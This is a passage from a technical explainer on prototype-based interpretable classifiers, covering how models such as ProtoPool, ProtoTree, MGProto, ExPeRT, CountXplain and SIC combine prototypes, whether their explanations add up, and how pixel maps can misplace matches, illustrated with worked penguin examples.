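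ProtoPool's other change is focal similarity, which subtracts a prototype's average match over all patches from its best match. In one example from the ProtoPool paper, the best match is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, so the activation is 5.58. The next table applies this rule to the penguin picture, keeping the original weights.

| Prototype | Best match | Average match | Activation | Adds to emperor | Adds to royal |
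|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 2.75 | 5.25 | 0 | 52.5 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| **Class score** | | | | **28.5** | **70** |

The royal penguin still wins, but its lead falls from 68 points to 41.5. The neck patch and the crests used to cancel out exactly, but now the neck patch outweighs the crests by 5 points.

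The parts still add up to the class scores, but each contribution depends on the whole picture. The royal beak matched patch 4 with a score of 8, patch 3 with 2 and patch 2 with 1. The model subtracts the average similarity over all four patches, so each patch takes away a quarter of its own similarity. Patch 4 adds 8 and takes away 2, and the two weaker matches take away another 0.75. Faint resemblances to a royal beak elsewhere in the picture therefore count against "royal penguin", which an explanation showing only the best-matching region leaves out.

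With focal similarity, a prototype that matches every patch equally well gets an activation of zero. Rymarczyk and colleagues wanted this effect because it stops prototypes from settling on uniform backgrounds. Focal similarity hardly affects accuracy on birds, which is 85.5% with it and 85.3% without it, but it does change what the prototypes show. Forty online workers rated the salience of the highlighted features from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 with ProtoPNet's version.

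### A path through a tree

In ProtoTree, a prototype's effect depends on which other prototypes the picture contains. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) puts one prototype at each branching point, or node, of a binary tree. The model measures the distance d between the prototype and the nearest image patch and treats e⁻ᵈ as the probability that the prototype is present. A perfect match gives a probability of 1, and a distance of about 0.69 gives 0.5. "Present" leads to the right branch and "absent" to the left.

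Each leaf at the bottom of the tree holds a probability for every class. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path to find how likely the picture is to reach each leaf. It then averages the leaves' class probabilities, weighted by these path probabilities.

An invented tree for the two penguins shows how this affects a breakdown. The first node checks for yellow crests and leads to "royal" if they are present. If they are absent, the second node checks for a royal beak. In this example, the crests have a probability of 0.4 and the beak 0.9.

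| Path | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Crests present | 0.40 | Royal |
| Crests absent, beak present | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | Royal |
| Crests absent, beak absent | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Emperor |

The probability of "royal" is 94%. If the beak's probability were zero, the probability of "royal" would fall to 40%, a loss of 54 percentage points. If the crests' probability were zero instead, it would fall to 90%, a loss of 4 points. If both were zero, it would fall to zero, a loss of 94 points. The separate losses add up to only 58 points because each prototype partly makes up for the absence of the other. If the crests were certain to be present, the beak would make no difference to the probability of "royal".

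Shapley values can still divide the total. If we start from a picture with neither part, the beak adds 90 points when it comes first and 54 when it comes second, for an average of 72. The crests add 40 when they come first and 4 when they come second, for an average of 22. These averages add up to the total of 94, but they are taken over both orders, even though the tree always checks the crests first.

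ProtoTree's own explanation is simpler because it shows one path through the tree, such as "red chest present, black wing present, black stripe near the eye absent" for a scarlet tanager. Nauta and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the path. On bird pictures, taking the leaf with the highest probability gave the same class as the full tree 99.9% of the time, and following the likelier branch at every node did so 98.7% of the time. A path contains 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than nine.

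These percentages measure agreement about the class, not the reasons for it. In the penguin tree, both methods choose the path "crests absent, beak present, therefore royal", which accounts for 54 of the 94 percentage points. The other 40 come from the branch where the crests are present, so the explanation presents the absence of crests as a step towards "royal" even though their possible presence supported that class. How often this happens in a real tree depends on how decisive its nodes are, which the agreement figures do not measure.

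On a single path, we can at least identify the least certain answer. Probabilities multiply along the path, so their logarithms add up. "Crests absent" has a probability of 0.6 and "beak present" has 0.9, so the answer about crests accounts for 83% of the negative logarithm of the path's probability. This percentage measures the answer's share of the uncertainty about the path, not its share of the support for the class.

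A prototype's position also matters. A different answer at the first node sends the picture into the other half of the tree, while a different answer near the bottom usually affects only a few species. But Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the top are sometimes less clear and meaningful than those near the leaves. Some also show background. On the path for one white-breasted nuthatch, one of the prototypes found in the picture is a patch of sky.

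Nauta and colleagues consider it an advantage that a prototype's absence can count as a reason, because this reduces the number of prototypes and resembles how people narrow down possibilities. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a model could call a bird a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, even though the same is true of many other species.

Elimination works if the picture certainly shows one of the species in the tree, but the objection is stronger when the picture may show something else. A picture that matches none of the prototypes goes left at every node and reaches the leftmost leaf with near certainty, so the model assigns it to whichever species that leaf favours. PIP-Net would give such a picture a score near zero for every class.

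### When the nearest prototype decides

Nearest-prototype classifiers do not combine evidence from all their prototypes. They predict the class of the prototype closest to the input. Learning vector quantization is an older family of these classifiers, usually with prototypes that stand for whole cases. Its generalized version, which Sato and Yamada introduced in 1995, trains the prototypes with a relative distance:

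relative distance = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the distance to the closest prototype of the correct class, and d⁻ is the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classification is correct. To explain a new prediction, when the correct class is not yet known, one can use the predicted class instead. The result is then never positive, and a value near zero means the two distances are almost equal, so the decision was close.

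If the nearest royal prototype is at a distance of 2 and the nearest emperor prototype is at 6, the relative distance is (2 − 6) / (2 + 6) = −0.5. Distances of 20 and 60 give the same result, although a picture that far from both prototypes resembles neither species. A breakdown should therefore report both distances as well as the relative distance.

Two prototypes receive all the credit for the decision, but neither is necessarily indispensable. Suppose a second royal prototype lies at a distance of 2.1. It plays no part in the original decision, but if the first royal prototype is deleted, the second takes its place and the relative distance changes only from −0.50 to −0.48.

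Even when a model doesn't simply add up its prototypes, a comparison between two of them can be split into contributions from the input's features. With squared Euclidean distance, the difference between the input's distances to the two prototypes is a sum with one term per feature. Suppose a patient has a blood-sugar value of 3 and a weight value of 1, both on a standardised scale. The nearest diseased prototype has values of 3 and 2, so its squared distance is 0 + 1 = 1. The nearest healthy prototype has values of 1 and 1, so its squared distance is 4 + 0 = 4. The difference is 3 in favour of "diseased", with blood sugar contributing +4 and weight −1. This breakdown is exact, but it describes how the patient differs from these two prototypes, not how much each prototype contributed.

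*Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare* (Rana, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of classifier to estimate disease risk from health checkups, with records from 92,174 people at a Japanese hospital. The system, ProtoPal, shows a person's nearest healthy and nearest diseased prototype, but it calculates the risk score from a slightly larger group. It draws the smallest sphere around the person that contains prototypes of both classes, then weights each prototype inside by one divided by its distance from the person. The risk is the diseased prototypes' share of the total weight.

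If diseased prototypes lie at distances of 2 and 4 and the first healthy one lies at 5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. The risk is 0.75 / 0.95, or 79%. The nearest prototype contributes 53 percentage points and the second contributes 26, which add up to the total risk. A second healthy prototype at a distance of 5.1 would not affect the score, because the sphere ends at 5. The score is above 50% whenever the nearest prototype is diseased, so it agrees with the simple rule.

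ProtoPal also simulates changes in lifestyle. In one example, an artificial patient's diabetes risk falls from 91.4% to about 47.0% when the patient adopts the habits of the nearest healthy prototype. This 44-point drop comes from new input values, some of which a second model has to estimate, so it is not that prototype's contribution to the original score.

A model can also compare prototypes in stages. *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (Angelov and Soares, 2020) ranks the prototypes by their error during training and compares them in overlapping pairs, keeping the one in each pair that is more similar to the input. If the prototypes kept from two successive pairs both have a similarity of at least 0.9, the model stops and takes its label from the better match. Otherwise, it moves down the list. A prototype further down may resemble the input even more closely but have no influence, so an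 accurate explanation has to include the order of the comparisons and where they stopped.

### Prototypes as alternatives within a class

Some models represent a prototype as a probability distribution instead of a single point. The centre of the distribution is the typical example, and its width shows how much variation the prototype covers. The similarity is the height of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve at the input. This height depends on the curve's width, so distance alone does not show which prototype counted more. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a wide prototype can respond strongly to a distant input, while a very narrow one may respond only to an almost exact match. In one dimension, at a distance of 3 from the centre, a curve with a standard deviation of 3 is about 18 times as high as one with a standard deviation of 1.

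MGProto and similar models represent each class as a mixture of several such curves. On a logarithmic scale, the score of a class with two prototypes is:

class score = log(π₁N₁ + π₂N₂)

N is the height of a prototype's curve at the input, and π is a learned weight for how common that prototype is within the class. Writing s for log(πN) makes this rule easier to compare with ProtoPNet's. If two prototypes each have s = 5, their class scores log(e⁵ + e⁵), or about 5.7, rather than the 10 that adding them would give. A second, equally good match adds only 0.7 because the prototypes are alternatives, and the picture only has to look like one of them.

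The natural way to divide the credit is by each prototype's share of the sum inside the logarithm, which statisticians call its responsibility. Two prototypes with s = 5 and s = 2 have responsibilities of 95% and 5%. Responsibilities always add up to 100%, but they divide the density rather than the class score.

Removing a prototype with responsibility r lowers the class score by −log(1 − r). In this example, the score is 5.05. Removing the stronger prototype lowers it by 3.05, and removing the weaker one lowers it by 0.05. When both prototypes have s = 5, removing either one lowers the score by 0.7, although each is an excellent match. A small drop can therefore mean either that the prototype matched badly or that another one matched equally well.

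The weight π can't replace responsibility because it is the same for every picture. A prototype with a large weight may have nothing to do with a particular prediction. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024), which describes another mixture model, reasonably uses such weights to decide which prototypes to delete.

The logarithm, not the Gaussian curves, stops the prototypes' contributions from adding up. *A differentiable Gaussian Prototype Layer for explainable Segmentation* (2023) describes a model that labels each region of an image. Its output for a class is a linear combination of the prototypes' probability masses, so their contributions add up to that output. They would no longer add up if one took the logarithm to compare classes by their odds.

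### Prototypes with numbers attached

A prototype regression model predicts a quantity, such as an age or a severity grade, and each prototype has its own value. The prediction is a weighted mean of these values, with more weight on prototypes that resemble the input. There are no classes to compare, so one breakdown covers the whole prediction.

Suppose a model estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound scan. Three prototypes have ages of 28, 30 and 34 weeks and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The estimate is their weighted average, 5.6 + 15 + 10.2 = 30.8 weeks. The table shows several ways to express each prototype's contribution to this estimate.

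| Prototype's age | Weight | Weight × age | Shift from a reference of 29 weeks | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 weeks | 0.2 | 5.6 | −0.2 | 31.5 |
| 30 weeks | 0.5 | 15.0 | +0.5 | 31.6 |
| 34 weeks | 0.3 | 10.2 | +1.5 | 29.4 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **30.8** | **+1.8** | |

The products of weight and age add up to the estimate but explain little, because they depend on where the scale starts. If the model measured age in weeks after week 20, the products would be 1.6, 5 and 4.2, and their proportions would change, although the prediction would be the same.

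Shifts from a reference age avoid this problem. A prototype's shift is its weight multiplied by the difference between its age and the reference. The shifts add up to the 1.8 weeks by which the estimate exceeds the reference of 29 weeks. As with Shapley values in the additive model, the reader has to know the reference. With a reference of 32 weeks, the 30-week prototype would have a shift of −1 instead of +0.5.

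Dropping a prototype gives yet another result, because the remaining weights must be rescaled to add up to 1. Without the 34-week prototype, the estimate is 20.6 / 0.7, or 29.4 weeks. In general, including a prototype with weight w moves the estimate by w / (1 − w) times the difference between the prototype's value and the full estimate. The 30-week prototype has the largest weight, but dropping it changes the estimate by only 0.8 weeks, compared with 1.4 for the 34-week one. Dropping a prototype that has the same value as the full estimate doesn't change the estimate, however large the prototype's weight.

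*INSightR-Net* (Hesse and Namburete, 2022) uses a weighted mean to grade diabetic damage in photographs of the retina from 0 to 4. Each of its 50 prototypes represents part of an image and has a fixed grade. A prototype's weight is its similarity multiplied by a learned importance. Because a weighted mean cannot fall outside the range of the values it averages, the prototypes have grades from −0.9 to 4.9 so that the model can reach both ends of the scale.

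They also replaced ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity with one roughly proportional to 1 divided by the squared distance, which gives close matches much more weight. The average number of prototypes needed to cover 80% of the total weight fell from 19.2 to 14.6, which is still a lot to show. In their example, the three most important prototypes hold 33% of the weight, so the 47 left out of the figure together have twice as much influence on the mean.

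*Prototype Learning for Explainable Brain Age Prediction* (Hesse, Dinsdale and Namburete, 2023) presents ExPeRT, a model for brain scans that gives weight only to prototypes within a fixed radius of the scan. The weight falls as the distance grows. Training makes the distance between a scan and a prototype roughly proportional to their difference in age. If no prototype lies within the radius, the model makes no prediction, although the paper uses the nearest prototype's age in such cases when measuring accuracy.

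ExPeRT's prototypes stand for whole scans because ageing changes the brain gradually and not in one small region. To compare two scans, the model matches their patches so as to minimise the total distance, which is the sum of the distances between matched patches, each multiplied by the strength of the match. The total distance to a prototype can therefore be split exactly among pairs of patches, but the age estimate can't, because the model converts each distance into a weight with a nonlinear function and then divides by the sum of all the weights.

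On fetal scans, ExPeRT's average error was 3.99 days, compared with 4.10 for an ordinary network with the same encoder and 4.22 for INSightR-Net. Hesse and colleagues also report that INSightR-Net's prototypes did not correspond to brain regions that indicate age. Its weights still added up correctly, so checking the sum would not have shown that the prototypes were poor explanations.

### Counting with prototypes

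PIP-Net keeps only the best match, so it detects whether a part is present but not how many times it occurs. *CountXplain* (Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues, 2025), which counts cells in microscope images, instead uses the matches at every location. It has six or eight prototypes, half for cells and half for background. At each location, the model multiplies the similarity to each prototype by that prototype's weight and adds up the results to get a density. It then sums the densities over the whole image to get the number of cells.

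Each prototype's contribution is therefore its weight times the sum of its similarities over all locations, measured in cells. If the contributions are 25, 14 and −5, the count is 34. Summing the weighted similarities over only part of the image shows which prototypes account for the cells counted there.

Weak matches are important because the model adds them up over all 32 by 32 locations in the density map. A prototype with a similarity of only 0.05 at each location and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,024, or about 5 cells, without a clear match anywhere. Another prototype with a negative weight can cancel this out, and a display of the best-matching patches would show neither effect.

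The prototype layer did not make the counts less accurate. On images with an average of 141 cells, CountXplain's average error was 3.42 cells, compared with 3.49 for the ordinary network it builds on and 37.24 for ExPeRT. Mohammed and colleagues argue that attaching a fixed value to each prototype is impractical when the counts vary so widely.

They also tested a model trained without the penalty that draws cell prototypes towards cells and background prototypes towards empty areas. On images with an average of 34 cells, the error was 2.60 instead of 2.59, but several of the "background" prototypes now looked like cells. A breakdown from that model would still add up to the correct count, but its labels would mislead readers.

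### The designs compared

| Design | How it combines prototypes | What a breakdown can report for each prototype | Do the parts add up to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | Sum of presence scores times non-negative weights | Points for each class | Yes, to the class score |
| ProtoPool | Sum of best match minus average match, times weights | Points for each class that shares it | Yes, to the class score |
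| ProtoTree | Product of probabilities along each path, then a weighted average of the leaves | "Present" or "absent", with a probability | No, because each effect depends on the other nodes |
| Learning vector quantization | Comparison of the nearest prototypes of competing classes | Distance, and whether it was the nearest of its class | No, but squared distances divide among the input's features |
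| Gaussian mixtures such as MGProto | Logarithm of a weighted sum of densities | Responsibility, or the fall in the score without it | No, although responsibilities add up to 100% |
| INSightR-Net and ExPeRT | Weighted mean of the prototypes' values | Weight, and shift from a reference value | Yes, if one adds the shifts to the reference |
| CountXplain | Weighted sum of similarities over all locations | Number of cells added or subtracted | Yes, to the count |

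## Which part of the input produced each match?

A breakdown shows how many points each prototype added, but not which part of the image produced them. To indicate this, ProtoPNet displays a heat map or a box beside each prototype. A separate procedure draws these displays after the prediction and does not affect the class scores.

### How ProtoPNet draws its boxes

The procedure starts with a 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores between one prototype and the patches of the picture. It enlarges this grid to the size of the picture, 224 by 224 pixels, by interpolating between the scores. The heat map is the enlarged grid laid over the picture in colour, and the box is the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of the map's values. Chen and colleagues use the map to identify "which part of the input image is most similar to the learned prototype".

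The map looks more detailed than it is. Each cell of the grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* warns that any smooth gradient in the overlay probably comes from the enlargement. In the penguin picture, the royal beak matches patch 3 with a score of 2 and the neighbouring patch 4 with a score of 8. The enlarged map shows a value of about 5 halfway between them, although the model never computed a similarity of 5.

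Even a prototype that matches nothing in the picture gets a box, because there is always a highest 5%. The box can also become very large when several patches have similar scores. For example, the penguin model's prototype for a black back and white belly matches patches 1 and 4 equally well. These patches are in opposite corners, so the smallest rectangle around both covers the whole picture.

### A patch can depend on the whole picture

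In most encoders, each patch describes much more of the picture than the square of pixels beneath it, so an enlarged grid can misplace a match. A convolutional layer computes each cell from a small neighbourhood of cells in the layer below, so the area of the picture that can influence a cell, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, most encoders in earlier part-prototype models have an average receptive field of 100% of the picture, and the smallest average is about 70%. A box around a bird's head may therefore leave out most of the pixels that could have affected the match.

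The position of a patch in the grid may not indicate which pixels mattered most. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a tiny network. Its input has 3 by 3 pixels, all 0 except for a 1 in the top left corner. Two convolutional layers shift the 1 down and to the right, and the second also reduces the resolution. In the resulting 2 by 2 grid, only the bottom right cell is active. Enlarging the grid would highlight the bottom right of the input, where every pixel is 0.

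That network is an invented worst case, but in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test trained models on bird pictures. They take the most activated prototype and draw its box, here around the highest 10% of the values. They then use an algorithm to search for small changes to the pixels outside the box that lower the prototype's activation as much as possible. These changes would have no effect if the box contained everything that mattered, but in one of the paper's examples the activation falls by 75%.

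In the penguin model, the same fall in the royal beak's activation would reduce its contribution from 80 points to 20. The royal penguin's lead would shrink from 68 points to 8, without any change to the pixels inside the box. But because the algorithm picks the most damaging changes it can find, the test measures how much the surroundings can affect the activation, not how much they did in the original picture.

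Sacha and colleagues also propose a way to train models so that their boxes are more accurate. During training, the model processes each picture twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's highlighted region masked. A penalty grows with the difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in some of the pictures with grey or noise, which encourages prototypes to rely on smaller regions.

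### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Other researchers keep the trained model and replace the map. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduces Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which divides a prototype's activation among the cells of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

PRP first assigns the whole activation to the best-matching patch, because the model doesn't use the others. It then divides this amount among the 128 numbers in the patch, giving more to those closer to the corresponding numbers in the prototype. If the squared differences for two of the numbers are 0.001 and 0.01, the first number gets about nine times as much. In the layers below, each cell receives a share in proportion to its positive contribution to the next layer. Negative contributions receive nothing.

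To test the method, Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in a set of training pictures. The trained ProtoPNet recognised all the test stop signs that had a square but only about 6% of those without one, so it had learned to rely on the square. Yet in ProtoPNet's heat maps, only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to respond to the square, and neither map marked it clearly.

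Removing those two prototypes lowered the accuracy on signs with a square to 21.6%, which seemed to confirm the heat maps. But retraining the last layer raised it again to 88.8%, so the remaining eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square.

In a second model, half of the training stop signs had a square. PRP's maps highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, but more weakly for three. ProtoPNet's heat maps suggested that only two prototypes responded to the square, and removing those two left the accuracy on signs with a square at 100%. Grouping the training pictures by their ten PRP maps separated signs with a square from those without one almost perfectly, so the researchers could remove the altered pictures before retraining.

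PRP can also distinguish between possible causes of a match that are close together in the image. Some horse photographs in a widely used image collection carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's heat map covers a corner where the watermark lies over grass, so a reader can't tell whether the watermark or the grass mattered. The PRP map highlights the letters of the watermark.

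Gautam and colleagues compare the two kinds of map with a relevance ordering test. They start from random noise and restore the original picture's pixels, beginning with those the map ranks highest. With a better map, the prototype's activation recovers sooner. On 50 stop signs, PRP did better than the enlarged grid. The test also found two prototypes that scored highly on pure noise, so a map of their "matching part" would have meant little.

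### Encoders with smaller receptive fields

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* changes both the map and the encoder. An algorithm calculates the exact receptive field of every patch. Each pixel then receives the highest similarity score among the patches whose receptive fields contain it. The paper's model, PixPNet, takes its patches from earlier layers of the encoder, where receptive fields are smaller, because every pixel would get the same value if every receptive field covered the whole picture.

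The paper repeats the relevance ordering test on bird pictures. The last three columns show the percentage of pixels that had to be restored to recover the prototype's original similarity. Lower figures are better, and a dash means the available PRP software did not support the encoder.

| Encoder | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Receptive-field map | Enlarged grid | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
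| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% | – |
| ResNet18 | 15.4% | 57.2% | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNet50 | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| VGG19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% | – |

The enlarged grid performs poorly throughout. With ResNet18, restoring pixels in the order the grid ranks them recovers the original similarity only when the image is almost complete. PRP performs much better than the grid with ResNet18, but no better with ResNet50.

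Smaller receptive fields can reduce accuracy. PixPNet's most accurate version classified 81.8% of the birds correctly, but its average receptive field was 100% of the image, so its maps could not narrow a match down to a part of the bird. The version with a receptive field of 9.7% was 6.5 percentage points less accurate.

A receptive field also contains every pixel that could have affected the match, but some of those pixels may not have affected it. To find out how much each one mattered, a method has to divide the activation among them.

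### Pixel values that add up

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies a list of formal requirements, or axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires the pixels' attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for this picture and its output for a baseline, such as a blank picture. Two others require the attribution to be zero for any pixel that has no effect on the output and nonzero for any pixel that changes it.

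ProtoPNet's maps violate all three. Their values do not add up to the distance the model used, and they can highlight pixels that had no influence. The 5% cutoff for the box also discards pixels that had an influence.

Shapley values satisfy every axiom on the list. Here the players are pixels, and the payoff is the distance between a prototype and the nearest patch. Calculating the values exactly would require running the network separately for every possible subset of pixels. ProtoPFaith, the method introduced in *Keep the Faith*, approximates them by passing averages and variances through the network instead of individual subsets. Even so, it takes about 90 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor, according to the paper's supplement.

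To compare ProtoPFaith with ProtoPNet's maps, Wolf and colleagues started with the training picture each prototype came from, which is at distance zero from the prototype. They blanked out the picture's pixels in each method's order of importance and measured how quickly the distance grew. On bird pictures with a ResNeXt50 encoder, the score for this growth was 3.72 with ProtoPFaith's order and 0.0004 with ProtoPNet's. The ratio of the two scores was above 1,000 for all eight combinations of dataset and encoder.

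The direction of this result is clear, but the ratio exaggerates the practical difference. A test that blanks out pixels favours Shapley values, because they measure what happens when pixels are missing. The largest ratio came from a chest X-ray model that had learned only three distinct prototypes, and duplicates of these multiplied the effect.

ProtoPFaith's maps are also harder to read. They spread over much of the picture, often including the background, so nobody can crop a distinct part out of them. Wolf and colleagues think this spread is accurate because the prototypes contain information from most of the picture. On chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's maps for pneumonia prototypes mostly highlighted the background, whereas ProtoPFaith's included parts of the lungs. The researchers see a trade-off between maps that are easy to understand and maps that match the computation.

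### From pixels to the class score

If the pixel attributions add up to each activation, the rest of the calculation is simple. Each activation equals a baseline value plus its pixel attributions. The class score is a weighted sum of activations, so the same weights also apply to the pixels:

contribution of pixel i to class k = sum over all prototypes j of (attribution of pixel i to activation j) × (weight of j for k)

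The sum of these contributions over all pixels, plus the weighted baseline values, equals the class score. If we replace each weight with the difference between two classes' weights, the same sum equals the margin between those classes.

Suppose a method divides the five penguin activations among the head, the body and the background, with baseline values of zero. The division below is invented, but the activations and weights come from the original example. Each entry is an attribution multiplied by the difference between the royal and emperor weights.

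| Prototype | Head | Body | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | −10 | −20 | 0 | −30 |
| Black back, white belly | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Royal beak | +50 | 0 | +30 | +80 |
| Royal yellow crests | +30 | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| **Total** | **+60** | **−22** | **+30** | **+68** |

Each row adds up to a margin contribution, and the columns show which part of the picture the points came from. In this example, the background supplies 30 of the 80 points for the royal beak, which a box around the beak would not show. The column totals can also mislead on their own, because the head's 60 points are 80 points for royal minus 20 for emperor.

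ProtoPFaith divides a distance among the pixels, but these shares do not carry over to ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity. Wolf and colleagues therefore drop the logarithmic similarity from the model. The class score is then a weighted sum of distances, so the pixels' shares fit into this calculation. Keeping the logarithm would require calculating the pixels' Shapley values for the activation itself.

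### SIC, a model built to add up

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, design a model for which the division among pixels needs no approximation. SIC's prototypes stand for whole cases. In the experiments, each class has three, and each one is the feature vector of a real training picture. A class's score is a fixed constant b plus its three similarities, each divided by a common number T:

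class score = b + (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / T

The feature vectors contain no negative numbers, so a prototype can raise its own class's score but never lower it.

SIC's encoder consists of B-cos layers, which replace the usual weighted sum with

output = (length of the input) × |cosine|^B × (sign of the cosine)

The cosine measures how well the input's direction matches that of the unit's weights, which have a length of 1. For any particular input, the output equals a weighted sum with each weight multiplied by |cosine|^(B − 1). Suppose B is 2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the inputs are 4 and 3. The input's length is 5 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 5 × 0.96², or about 4.6. The adjusted weights are 0.576 and 0.768, so the two inputs contribute about 2.3 each.

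For a given picture x, every layer can be written in this way, and multiplying the layers' matrices together gives a single matrix W(x). The output is W(x) times x. Each pixel's contribution to an output value is the pixel's value multiplied by its entry in the matrix, and the contributions add up exactly to that output value.

Wolf and colleagues give the proof in SIC's supplement. Completeness follows directly because a product of this kind is the sum of its terms. The proof leaves out the constant b, so the pixel contributions add up to the class score minus b. For all the axioms, the proof treats W(x) as fixed while explaining a particular picture. This doesn't affect completeness, which concerns a single picture, but it matters for axioms about what happens when the input changes.

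In the example above, setting the first input to 0 changes the cosine to 0.8 and lowers the output by 2.7, to 1.9. This drop is larger than the input's contribution of 2.3 because the adjusted weights change too. SIC's contributions therefore account for the score of the existing picture, but they do not show exactly how the score would change if part of the picture were missing.

Wolf and colleagues also tested SIC on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed or replaced. SIC scored 0.97 for "completeness", compared with 0.75 for ProtoPNet. Completeness here is not the axiom but an average of several checks, such as whether the picture keeps its class when only the parts marked as important remain. A separate score compares the parts' importance with the effect of removing them, and on this SIC scored 0.72 and ProtoPNet 0.24. Wolf and colleagues suggest that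 SIC's score may be lower because they add up the contributions within each part without adjusting for the part's size.

SIC shows contribution maps for both the new picture and the training pictures behind its prototypes. In one example, it barely recognised a cat with only one visible eye, and the maps of its cat prototypes highlighted two eyes. A map for one television prototype also highlighted a keyboard, which suggests that the model had learned to associate keyboards with televisions. However, the coloured maps leave out pixels that count against the class, so the contributions readers see do not add up to the score, although the full list does.

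On chest X-rays, SIC was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks (79.1% compared with 79.8%). The gap was larger on 120 dog breeds (83.5% compared with 87.2%).

### In what respect are two patches alike?

Even a perfect map would show only where a match occurred, and not whether colour, shape or texture produced it.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Nauta, Jutte and colleagues alter one visual characteristic of an image at a time and measure the effect on the prototype's activation. They change the hue by replacing every colour with its opposite. They reduce saturation by blending the image with a greyscale copy, and contrast by blending it with a uniform grey. They smooth away texture with a noise-removal filter. To disturb local shapes, they cut the image into 25 horizontal stripes and shift the upper part of each sideways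 by 5 to 10 pixels.

importance of a characteristic = activation for the original picture − activation for the altered picture

In the penguin model, if reversing the colours lowered the royal beak's activation from 8 to 5, hue would have an importance of 3 and would account for 30 points of the royal score. The importance values for the five characteristics don't necessarily add up to the activation, because the alterations overlap (removing texture can also blur shapes) and an altered picture may match the prototype best at a different patch.

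One of the paper's prototypes comes from a spotted catbird, a green bird with pale spots. Texture, contrast and saturation mattered for this prototype, while hue was unimportant, even though a person would probably look for something green. Nauta and colleagues checked this by finding the pictures of other species that activated the prototype most strongly. These showed high-contrast dots and were not consistently green.

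The researchers also calculate a global importance by averaging the effect over all the training pictures. With 200 species, only about one picture in 200 shows the prototype's own species, so a characteristic that matters for a good match can have little effect on the average. For a single prediction, the importance calculated from the picture being classified is more relevant.

### Shared features in tables

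Table columns have names, so there is no need to search for a location, but a reader shown a prototype with 30 columns still can't tell which of them matter. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) mark the features that were important both for the new case and for its nearest prototype. They calculate each feature's importance separately for the two cases, for example with Shapley values, and multiply the two results. In the simplest version, they mark each feature whose product is above the average. In an example about apple quality, this selects size, sweetness and ripeness from seven features.

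The marked features need not have similar values. In an example with diabetes data, the method marks glucose even though the patient's value is 102 and the prototype's is 62. An optional step squares the importance scores, which removes their signs. The method might then mark a feature that supports the predicted class in one case and counts against it in the other.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also change how they choose prototypes, so that different prototypes highlight different features. In the diabetes example, the original method chose a prototype whose only important feature in common with the patient was glucose. The new method chose a different prototype that also shared age and a measure of family history.

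A random forest, which combines many decision trees, makes the original prediction, and the method chooses these prototypes afterwards to approximate the forest's predictions. On the diabetes data, predicting the class of the nearest prototype gave the same answer as the forest in 83% to 96% of cases, depending on the settings. The marked features are therefore a guide to comparing two cases, and they do not add up to the forest's score. Karolczak and Stefanowski have not yet tested whether the marks help people understand a prediction.

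## How many prototypes must be shown to guarantee the prediction?

Contributions and maps describe only the prototypes shown in an explanation, so the reader can't tell from them whether the omitted prototypes could have changed the answer. Soria and colleagues built the penguin example to show that such prototypes can change it.

In the original picture, the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47, and the royal beak has the highest activation, 8. ProtoPNet usually explains a prediction by listing the most activated prototypes. If it lists only one here, the explanation amounts to "this is a royal penguin because it has a royal beak".

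Suppose a second picture has higher activations for the emperor's beak (6 instead of 1) and its neck patch (7 instead of 3), while the other three activations stay the same. The royal beak is still the strongest match, so the same explanation fits. But the emperor penguin now gets 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 points while the royal penguin still gets 115, so the model predicts an emperor penguin.

Soria and colleagues call an explanation "misleading" or "optimistic" if it also fits a picture that the model would classify differently. They ask how many prototypes an explanation must list to rule out any such picture.

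### Facts that settle the prediction

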